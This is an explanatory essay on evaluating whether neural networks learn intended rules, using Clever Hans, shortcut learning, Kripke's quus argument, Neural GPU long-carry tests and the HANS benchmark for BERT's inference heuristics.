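# How to tell whether a learned system has acquired a specific rule: aggregate scores and behavioural tests

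## What it means to have learned a rule, and why a score can mislead

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of step-by-step instructions. Most such systems today are neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. Researchers give the program many inputs paired with correct outputs, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the correct ones. They then measure it on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. When the test goes well, researchers often say the system has learned a rule, such as addition, logical deduction or a law of physics. Their evidence is usually an aggregate score, a single number averaged over the whole test set, such as the percentage of right answers.

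A rule here is a mapping from inputs to outputs that holds for every input in a stated domain. Addition, for example, gives one output for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs nobody has written down. An algorithm is a procedure for computing a rule. Schoolchildren add column by column from the right, carrying where needed. Someone who combines two heaps of marbles and counts them all computes the same rule with a different algorithm.

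### Three claims of rising strength

"The network has learned addition" can mean that it answers well on typical inputs, meaning ones that resemble the test set. It can also mean that the network adds correctly on the whole domain, say every pair of numbers up to nine digits, or that it uses a particular algorithm, such as carrying from right to left. Each claim is stronger than the one before. A system can do well on typical inputs and fail badly on a rare kind. Even flawless answers on the whole domain would not show which algorithm the network uses, since networks trained on clock arithmetic can reach the same answers by different procedures.

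A test score directly measures performance only on typical inputs. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a running memory, to work out the output of short computer programs. They also had it add two numbers of equal length, and it reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers. In a section headed "Critique", they warned that "imperfect prediction might be achieved in a multitude of ways", some of which rely heavily on memorisation. A system could add each column separately and ignore carries, which gives the right answer whenever no carry occurs. Or it could memorise every sum of two-digit numbers and treat a long addition as a string of short ones. They did not know how far their own network's procedure was from real addition, and they could not find out from this experiment because the training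 and test numbers came from the same distribution.

Zaremba and Sutskever also measured the 99% while giving the network the correct earlier digits of each answer before it predicted the next one (a practice known as teacher forcing). They noted that the figure would almost surely have been lower if the network had written the whole answer unaided. The accuracy appears to count single characters, since they put random guessing on their program task at about 8.3%, or one symbol in twelve. A network that gets each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a ten-digit answer completely right only about 90% of the time.

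### What a percentage can and cannot exclude

Column-by-column addition without carries is a rival rule, meaning a different rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on most or all ordinary test items. If the two rules disagree on a share q of the test items, a system that follows the rival exactly scores 1 − q. When q is 0.01, the system scores 99% without following the intended rule.

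The same arithmetic shows that a high score can rule out many wrong rules. With random nine-digit numbers, a system that ignored carries would get a little over half its digits right, and under 1% of its complete sums. The two-digit memoriser would get about three quarters of its digits right. Both results are far below 99%, so Zaremba and Sutskever's network was using neither of the two strategies they give as examples. The remaining alternatives have a small q, such as a rule that carries correctly over a few columns but fails when a carry has to travel through many.

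The value of q depends on the test set as well as on the two rules. Random sums contain few long carries, so q is much larger for the same two rules on a test full of sums with long carries. A diagnostic test is a behavioural test built only from inputs on which the intended rule and a rival give different answers. On such a test q equals 1, so a system that follows the rival scores zero, however well it did on earlier tests.

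When a system makes no errors on a test, we can still bound its true error rate. If that rate is p for a certain kind of item, the chance that the system answers n random items correctly is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score on 1,000 random items therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.3%. This bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the items. If a system adds small numbers correctly 10,000 times, the same calculation puts its error rate on small numbers below 0.03% but gives no bound for large ones. A test can also miss rare errors within the distribution. A system that departs from addition on one random item in a million will pass a 10,000-item test without a mistake 99 times in 100.

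A more general way to weigh a result is the likelihood ratio:

P(result, if the system follows the intended rule) / P(result, if the system follows the rival)

To update the odds that a system learned the intended rule rather than a rival, a researcher multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the system's answers under the intended rule divided by their probability under the rival. On items where the two rules agree, both make the same answers equally probable (assuming equal rates of random slips), so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such items the test includes.

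An aggregate score can omit evidence that the researchers already have. Suppose a test has 1,000 random items, with q at 0.01. A system that adds correctly but slips at random on 1% of items should score about 99%, and so should a system that follows the rival rule exactly. A score of 99% is equally probable for each. The list of wrong items would distinguish them, because the first system's errors would be scattered across the test, while the second's would fall exactly on the items where the two rules give different answers.

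### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions and counted the taps of his hoof. Hans also seemed to read number cards, spell words, know the calendar and name musical notes. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a veterinarian, found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, a 1907 book by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that followed.

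Pfungst's main method was to vary whether anyone present knew the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. Pfungst repeated each problem immediately after letting the questioners know the answer, and Hans got 29 right. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% when nobody had. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

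The likelihood ratio shows why the trials in which nobody knew the sum gave much stronger evidence than those in which the questioner knew it. The intended rule is addition, and the rival is something like "tap until the questioner gives a sign". When the questioner knows the sum, both rules lead to the right answer, so 29 out of 31 is about equally probable under either. Years of successful shows had been evidence of this kind. When nobody knows the sum, the rules predict different scores. Suppose a horse that adds gets nine in ten right, and a horse that reads people gets one in ten right by luck. If the trials are independent, a score of 3 out of 31 is then 9^25 (about 7 × 10^23) times more probable for the horse that reads people. The exact figure depends on these assumptions, but no plausible adjustment brings the ratio down to 1.

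Pfungst next looked for the sign. With large blinders on, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier test with smaller blinders had given a less clear result, because in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge. He was right in 72% of these doubtful trials, which von Osten counted as trials without sight. Pooling them that way makes Hans appear to get more than half his answers right without seeing the questioner, compared with 24% in the trials where he definitely saw nothing.

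The sign was a change in posture that the questioners didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped.

Pfungst then used the sign to make Hans answer wrongly, which critics have sometimes said he never managed to do. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. He asked for 13, waited until 20, and got 20. Twenty-six trials of this sort came out the same way. This is close to an ideal diagnostic test, and better evidence than Hans's failures when the questioner didn't know the answer. A horse can fail for many reasons, including nerves. But addition gives 7, the posture rule gives 14, and it is hard to think of another reason for a horse to tap 14.

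### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of the same problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement.

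At least three rules would produce that score. The first classifies by shape, as the researchers intended. The second counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. The third uses position and ignores the object altogether. All three pass an in-distribution test, whose items come from the same process as the training data, and adding more such items will not distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested the network on out-of-distribution items, which come from a different process. In these pictures position no longer went with shape, and the network did no better than random guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

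Geirhos and colleagues call such a rival rule a shortcut. It works because some feature happens to go with the right answer in both the training and the test data. In one of their real-world examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

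An unfamiliar test item doesn't always show which rule a system has learned. Randomising the size of the stars and moons would expose a system that counts pixels, but not one that relies on position. White noise would be unfamiliar to any image classifier, but it has no right answer. In the most informative items, as with Pfungst's 14, the rival rule predicts a specific, different answer. Researchers have made pictures of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and standard networks of that period classified them as elephants. Blurring the cat would also have caused errors, but they wouldn't have shown that the networks were relying on texture.

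### Competence and performance

These cases show the difference between competence, the ability a test is meant to measure, and performance, the result on the test. Hans performed excellently in arithmetic but had no competence in it. Geirhos and colleagues write that people comparing animals with humans often tacitly assume that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They see a parallel in deep learning. Because people recognise objects by shape, it seems natural to assume that a network that recognises objects also uses shape. They suggest a rule of thumb from animal psychology, that we should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result.

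Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave language models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every intermediate state before the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it wrote the correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90. In some of the other 66, the model may have computed the sum properly and only recorded the states wrongly, since a single wrong state was enough to fail the check. Even so, a correct sum was poor evidence that the model had followed the procedure.

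Performance can also fall short of competence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* points out that a person who forgets to carry a digit in a long sum may still mean addition by "plus". Defenders of a network can excuse its errors in the same way, sometimes rightly, but the danger is that any failure can be excused as a slip. The pattern of errors offers a partial check, because slips should be irregular and more common in longer tasks. By contrast, the encyclopedia describes a speaker who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Each answer is exactly one too low, so a different rule is a better guess than a series of slips.

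### Plus, quus and the appeal to simplicity

How far can testing go, then? Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, gave an argument that no finite set of answers picks out one rule. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5

Suppose a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and says 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" the person had always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, every answer in the person's past fits both functions, so the likelihood ratio for the whole record is 1 and the record favours neither. Testing 68 plus 57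 would rule out this version of quus but not one with a higher threshold. For any finite test, infinitely many rules agree with addition on every item and differ from it elsewhere.

The natural reply is that plus is simpler, and nobody learns quus. Kripke considers simplicity and rejects it, but his question is different from an evaluator's. His sceptic grants perfect knowledge of everything a person has ever done or thought, and asks what fact makes "plus" mean addition. Someone evaluating a network only needs to predict its output for 68 plus 57, and can reasonably use simplicity and knowledge of how networks learn to do so. Geirhos and colleagues list what shapes a network's preferences among rules, or its inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the goal set for training and the method of adjustment. The usual method, gradient descent, favours simple functions. Unless something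 in the data or the design singles out 57, an evaluator can reasonably assume from the start that a threshold there is very unlikely.

A preference for simplicity rules out quus as originally defined, but it does much less against shortcuts, because what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person. Position was the easy rule for the star-and-moon network, and "stop when the head goes up" is much simpler than arithmetic. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the standard training goal for classifiers makes this worse by encouraging a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. A general preference for simplicity may therefore well favour the rival rule. Specific knowledge of the learner is more useful. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from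 taking the position shortcut, so an evaluator could have ruled out that rival before testing such a network.

Thresholds like the one in quus also occur in trained models. Barman and colleagues trained models on addition up to a certain number of digits and found that accuracy was nearly perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. They tried six remedies from the literature, and several extended the range, but none removed the collapse. "Add correctly up to the longest length in training, and do something else after that" is a quus-like rule, and the training data explains why the threshold falls where it does.

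Whether such a collapse shows a lack of competence is open to dispute. Barman and colleagues argue that a system with the rule should get worse gradually, not suddenly, as memory and precision run short. But a network's way of encoding the position of each digit can itself break down at lengths not included in its training, and they cite work in which success on longer sums depends strongly on that encoding. A defender could call this a performance limit, like a pocket calculator running out of display. That defence may support the idea that the network has something addition-like inside it, but it cannot support the claim that the network computes addition on the longer numbers.

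Barman and colleagues also apply Kripke's argument to diagnostic testing, arguing that a harder test is still a finite list of cases and that passing it shows only mastery of that list. The argument is logically sound, and it limits what anyone should claim from a test result. A test can distinguish the intended rule from rival rules that somebody has thought of, and it is most useful when the learner might really have picked up those rivals from its training data. It may miss rivals that nobody has considered. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have very poor colour vision. Intensive investigation revealed that the rats were smelling the paint.

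## Addition in a small network: right on random numbers, wrong on long carries

In 2015 a kind of neural network added random numbers 2,000 binary digits (bits) long without a mistake. A year later, researchers tested whether such networks could also handle long carries.

The network was the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It works on a grid of cells, each holding a short list of numbers. The input runs along one edge of the grid, with the first number (lowest bit first), then a plus sign, then the second number. The network updates all the cells at once, computing each cell's new contents from that cell and its near neighbours. It repeats this update once for every symbol in the input, and the answer appears along the same edge as the input. A longer sum gets a longer grid and more updates, but the update stays the same and has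 only about 30,000 adjustable parameters. This design seems to suit addition, since carrying is also a small local step that repeats along the number.

### A perfect score on 2,000-bit numbers

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits, with about 10,000 random examples at each length. They counted a test answer as right only if every bit was right. The network scored 100% at 2,000 bits, about the longest input their software could handle. They compared it with two recurrent networks. One had an attention mechanism, which lets a network look back at any part of its input, and scored 100% at 20 bits, 73% at 25 and 0% at 100. The other had a stack for memory and scored 88% at 100 bits but 0% at 200. Both scored 0% at 2,000 bits.

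The Neural GPU's figures come from the best of 729 training runs with different seeds (random starting points) and settings. Usually only a few of the 729 networks handled 2,000-bit numbers, though many more handled 200-bit numbers. The claim was therefore about what this design can learn rather than what it usually learns.

Even so, this was much better evidence than the 99% accuracy that Zaremba and Sutskever reported for nine-digit sums, because the test numbers were a hundred times longer than any in training. The network therefore could not have memorised the sums or learned a rule that stops working beyond the longest length in training.

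### Why random sums rarely test a long carry

Take two random binary numbers and look at one column. With probability 1/4 both bits are 1, and the column starts a carry. With probability 1/2 exactly one bit is 1, and the column passes on any carry that reaches it. With probability 1/4 both bits are 0, and an incoming carry stops there. A long carry therefore needs a column that starts it and then an unbroken run of columns that pass it on. For numbers of n bits, ignoring a small correction at the top end:

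expected number of carries that pass through k or more further columns = n × 1/4 × (1/2)^k

For n = 2,000 and k = 20 this gives about 0.0005, or one such carry in roughly 2,100 random sums. A network that failed on all of these sums and no others would still score 99.95%. A test of 1,000 random sums would more often than not contain no such carry, and the network would then score 100%.

Making random numbers longer does little to test long carries, because doubling the number of bits adds only one column to the expected longest carry. In a random 2,000-bit sum, the longest carry typically passes through about nine columns, which would fit easily inside a 20-bit training example. The 2015 test used numbers far longer than those in the training data, but its carries were hardly any longer.

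### What happened on long carries

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, first confirmed the good scores. (Sutskever was an author of both papers.) Their trained networks got over 99% of random sums right on sums much longer than those in training, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. They then built sums with long carries, and the networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary columns.

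To reduce errors on long carries, Price and colleagues put them into the training data. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training could be longer than 20. The resulting network usually got carries of length 20 right and carries of length 30 wrong.

In decimal, a column passes a carry on only when its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Most decimal networks became unreliable after about six columns. The chance of a carry passing through six decimal columns, (1/10)^6, is roughly one in a million, as is the chance of one passing through 20 binary columns, (1/2)^20. In each base, the networks broke down at about the point where random training examples stop supplying carries that long, which suggests that the training data determined the limit. The attempted remedy fits this reading, since the new limit was near the longest carry that the new data could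 contain. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a consistent result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It measures how quickly the influence of a carry fades over one digit in each number base, and uses that to predict how many different integers a transformer needs in training before it generalises on several arithmetic tasks.

The seed also affected how long a carry a network could handle. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to get more than half its sums wrong. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits. About 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, 1% to at least 52, and the best one to 112. From this pattern, they roughly estimated that finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million seeds.

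Testing on random sums would be almost useless for picking out the good seeds. Only about one random 100-digit sum in 2.4 million has a carry that passes through eight or more further columns. A network that starts to fail when a carry passes through 8 further columns would therefore get practically the same score as one that starts to fail at 112.

A multiplication network with under 1% error on random 100-digit decimal products got 2 × 2 right, but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible products of two single-digit numbers written this way. Networks from different seeds failed on different padded products, so Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks would remove these errors. By contrast, all the networks failed on long carries.

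*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018), a survey of systems that learn programs, suggests testing a learner that seems to be squaring numbers on much larger numbers, or on tricky ones such as −6. The Neural GPU passed the first kind of test, on huge random numbers, but failed the second, on tricky numbers of modest size.

### Does the 112-carry network have the rule?

One can argue that learning a rule is a matter of degree. The 1,121 networks form a scale, and any line between 9 and 112 columns would be arbitrary. The best network is also good enough for any use with random numbers, since a random decimal sum would need about 10^112 digits before a 112-column carry became likely. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how much of addition a network has acquired than whether it has acquired it.

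Wei (2026) takes the opposite view in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*. If a rule has no exceptions, Wei argues, any accuracy below 100% proves that the network has instead learned a pattern that happens to match the right answers on data like the training data. A child who understands addition does not occasionally work out 2 + 2 as 5. Price and colleagues described a similar standard, the "true algorithm", which gives the right output for every conceivable input.

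The natural objection to the strict view, that any failure disqualifies a system, is that people and real machines also fail at some length, so nothing would count as able to add. A defender of the strict view can answer that when a calculator runs out of digits or a person makes a slip, the failure reflects a limit of performance, not of competence.

This defence depends on why a system fails, and it doesn't work well for the Neural GPU. Lack of room is a poor explanation for its errors, because the grid and the number of updates grow with the input. A calculator short of room would fail on long numbers whatever their carries, but these networks added long numbers correctly and failed on long carries.

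Random slips don't explain the failures on long carries either. If a typical decimal network had a fixed chance of losing the carry at each column, that chance would have to be about 8% for the network to fail half the time on carries of 8 columns. A random 100-digit sum involves about 50 carries from one column to the next, so this network would get only about one random sum in 75 right. The networks that Price and colleagues describe got more than 99 in 100 right. Even for the network that lasted to 112 columns, such slips would lower the score on random sums to about 73%. The errors come from the length of the carry itself, so they are part of the procedure that the network learned.

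The strict view seems right that the best network does not compute addition on all whole numbers. But a rule always has a stated domain, and a narrower claim could still be true, for instance that the network adds correctly whenever no carry is longer than 50 digits. (The safe limit must be below 112, where half the answers are already wrong.) Networks can then differ by degree in the size of this domain, but the degree view can't support the idea that a larger domain brings a network closer to the right procedure. The 112-carry network may fail for the same reason as the others, but at longer carries.

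The choice of scale also matters. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) defines two. "Probabilistic" length generalisation is the greatest length at which a system gets a handful of random problems all right. "Robust" length generalisation also requires perfect answers on a set of structured problems. For binary addition, the paper rates the Neural GPU at 2,000 or more on the first scale and at most 20 on the second.

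### Small networks in 2025 and 2026

Several designs newer than the Neural GPU have added numbers well over 2,000 digits long. They rely on special architectures or special training, and few have been properly tested on long carries. Ordinary transformers trained only on short sums have not reached that length. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a small standard transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits scored 0% at 100 digits.

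Papazov and colleagues trained their own system on step-by-step records of an expert program doing sums on a grid, instead of on questions and answers alone. After it trained on 20 examples with at most three binary digits, they found no errors when it added numbers of up to 3,850 digits. The decimal version reached 2,450 digits from 225 examples, and both tests stopped because the computer ran out of memory. But their random test uses only ten pairs at each length, and ten right answers alone are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

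The structured test uses numbers made of one repeated digit, and it never requires a carry to travel through a run of columns that pass it on. When both binary numbers are all 1s, every column starts its own carry. In 444 + 555, every column would pass a carry on, but no column starts one. The test has no sum like 999 + 1, where the carry from the units column must pass through the other two. The system may well handle such sums, because it works one cell at a time and can hold the carry in memory between columns, so a long carry may be no harder than a short one, but the test doesn't confirm this.

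Wei reports 100% accuracy on addition of up to a million digits after training on 16 digits. The system, a neural cellular automaton related to the Neural GPU, applies one learned local update across a grid until nothing changes. It also forces its values back to discrete states, which stops small errors from building up and so addresses one way a carry could fade. The length is less impressive as a test of carries, because a random binary sum of a million digits typically has no carry through more than about 18 further columns.

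In a second paper, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a 321-parameter automaton on products of 2- to 6-bit numbers. With all ten seeds, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error. The test at each length above 16 bits used 50 random pairs, so by the 3/n bound the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, and Wei reports no separate test of long carries. Five alternative networks also predicted single steps of the procedure with 100% accuracy, but all five fell to 0% when they had to repeat the step on numbers larger than those in training, so single-step accuracy could not be used to tell which network could multiply.

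For very short numbers, a researcher can test every possible pair. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) did this with cellular automata that add 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. On random tests, the adders got every bit right for all ten seeds. Zhechev and Walas then tested retrained adders on every pair. Eleven of thirteen 4-bit adders were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two failed on one pair each. The two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. A test of 1,000 random sums would usually miss errors that rare.

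Zhechev and Walas also watched the carry move across the grid as a wave, taking about 3.5 updates per bit. Training runs lasted at most 128 updates, enough for a carry to cross about 36 columns at that speed. When they let four adders run longer, three had lost most of their right answers by update 256. Exhaustive testing can't go much further, since there are already about a trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers.

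Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. To pass, a network must add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs correctly. A network that failed whenever a carry passed through three or more further columns would score about 99.7% and pass. The checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries, so a perfect total is much better evidence of correct addition than a pass. *MicroAdder*, by evindor, reports a score of 10,010 out of 10,010 for a trained transformer with 57 parameters.

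Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a much larger test of long carries in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), in an appendix headed "Does the Model Truly Learn Addition?" They trained an ordinary 14-million-parameter transformer on short sums, had it answer sums one digit longer, added its answers to the training data, and repeated the process. With numbers written lowest digit first, a network that started from 16 digits reached near-perfect scores at 100 digits. For the carry test, they used networks that had started from 10 digits and trained on their own answers up to 19. They built at least 500 sums for each carry length up to 20, because random training sums almost never contain the longest carries.

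Accuracy stayed near perfect at every carry length when the lowest digit came first, but dropped to 80% on carries across all 20 digits when numbers were written in the usual order. The networks still handled much longer carries than a typical decimal Neural GPU, which manages 7 to 9 digits, and this did not require long carries in the training data. The test stopped at 20 digits, so it doesn't show whether the network that adds random 100-digit numbers can carry across all 100.

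## Sentence inference: a test set built to expose word-overlap guessing

Addition is defined exactly, so researchers could work out in advance which sums would expose a network that mishandles long carries. Rules about language are harder to define. One common test is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradict it, or do neither, which is labelled "neutral". For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

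For some years, researchers treated NLI scores as a measure of language understanding because they regarded entailment and contradiction as central to what sentences mean (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, *Lost in Inference*, 2024). One of the most popular tests was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which BERT's developers used to claim the best results of the time. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Researchers first train it to predict hidden words in a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples of one task. After fine-tuning on MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, BERT gets about 84% of new pairs right.

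People understandably took that score to show a grasp of sentence structure, because doing the task properly requires noticing who did what to whom. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer", although both sentences use the same words.

### A shortcut in the training data

To write MNLI's hypotheses, crowdworkers were given a premise and had to write sentences that it entailed or contradicted. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers may have saved effort by reusing the premise's words in the entailed sentences.

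The training set fits that suggestion. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched it for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and found 2,158 where the premise entails the hypothesis and only 261 where it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A second crude rule, about the word "not", would let a system get those 133 right.

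The 261 pairs are less than 0.07% of the training set. Suppose a system always answered "entailment" when the words overlapped completely and judged all the remaining pairs correctly. If the test set has the same mix, this system would get only six or seven of the 9,815 pairs wrong, lowering its score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Complete overlap occurs in well under 1% of pairs, too few to account for BERT's 84%. But other evidence suggests that a model can earn much of its MNLI score without using sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues also tested Decomposable Attention, which scored 72% on MNLI even though it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The lawyer saw the actor" from "The actor saw the lawyer".

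### Three heuristics and a balanced test

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three rules of thumb, or heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. But "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but the artist may not have slept.

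Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template supplies 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. To avoid introducing other difficulties, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. Where a pair depends on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant patterns. They also merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "non-entailment", because the difference between them was often unclear.

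Four models were trained on MNLI: BERT, Decomposable Attention, ESIM (which reads words in sequence) and SPINN (which receives each sentence's grammatical tree). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the HANS figures in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99, 100, 97 | 1, 2, 3 | 50 |
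| ESIM | 77 | 98, 100, 99 | 1, 2, 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96, 96, 93 | 2, 6, 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95, 99, 98 | 16, 4, 16 | 55 |

The four models scored much like a system that always answers "entailment", which would get 100% of these pairs right in one column and 0% in the other. Random guessing would also average 50%, but it would get about half right in each column. BERT got 97% of pairs right when the heuristic was right and 12% when it was wrong. A model that simply didn't know the answer should get about half of the second group right, so a score as low as 12% takes a consistent tendency to give the wrong answer.

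### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

The 100 networks behaved almost identically on MNLI. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs on average. All 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

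On HANS the runs differed widely. When the overlap heuristic gave the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. Some constructions were hard for every run, and none got more than 4% of the misleading passives right.

Random variation in which test pairs HANS contains can't explain these differences between runs. With 1,000 swap pairs, it would typically move a score near the mean of 19% by about one point, but the standard deviation between runs was 17 points.

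Differences between runs on an ordinary test set may mean much less. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the standard-sized BERT on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points, but the estimated figure with unlimited test items was 0.21. The 15% of runs that scored best on a validation set, the data normally used to choose between runs, beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger version of BERT, however, most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

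Some evidence also suggests that the 100 networks fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who tested whether they could gradually change one network's internal numbers into another's without a large rise in error along the way. The resulting groups were essentially the same as those based on HANS overlap scores. This suggests that the better networks found a different kind of solution, though even the best of them was wrong on nearly half of the misleading overlap pairs.

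A single run can support a claim about one trained network, but not about BERT in general. The first HANS study reported 0% for BERT on subject-object swaps, which is the bottom of the range in the later 100 runs. It also reported that BERT did slightly worse than SPINN on misleading subsequence pairs, at 4% against 6%. The 100 BERT runs ranged from 1% to 14% on those pairs, so another seed could have put BERT ahead.

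Comparisons between methods have the same problem. The standard deviation between runs on misleading overlap pairs was 12 points, so the difference between two single runs of plain BERT has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). If one run of a new training method beats one BERT run by 17 points, the gap may only reflect a luckier seed. Estimating BERT's mean to within five points, at 95% confidence, would take about 22 runs, which is one reason to report results for each seed.

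McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. They suggest using models with a stronger built-in preference for sentence structure, or training sets with a wider range of constructions.

### Unfamiliar sentences or a real heuristic?

HANS could be unfair to models trained on MNLI. Few MNLI pairs resemble the misleading ones in HANS, so the models may have failed because the sentences were new to them. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) generalize this objection in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, arguing that a test is fair only if the training data contains enough to determine the right answers. To learn what "if A then B" means in logic, for instance, a system has to see all four combinations of true and false for A and B. If one is missing,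 more than one rule fits the data.

In the HANS study, McCoy and colleagues partly agree. They attribute much of the failure to MNLI, which has few examples showing that word order matters for inference. Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably represented the distinction but hadn't learned to use it for inference. This is a good defence of BERT's ability to learn, but it doesn't support the claim that the fine-tuned network had learned entailment.

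Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain which pairs the models got wrong. In the first study, BERT got 100% of passives right when the premise entailed the hypothesis, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It got 0% right when the premise didn't, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The premises have the same form, so trouble with passives should have caused errors on both. A model that answered "entailment" every time would get the same scores.

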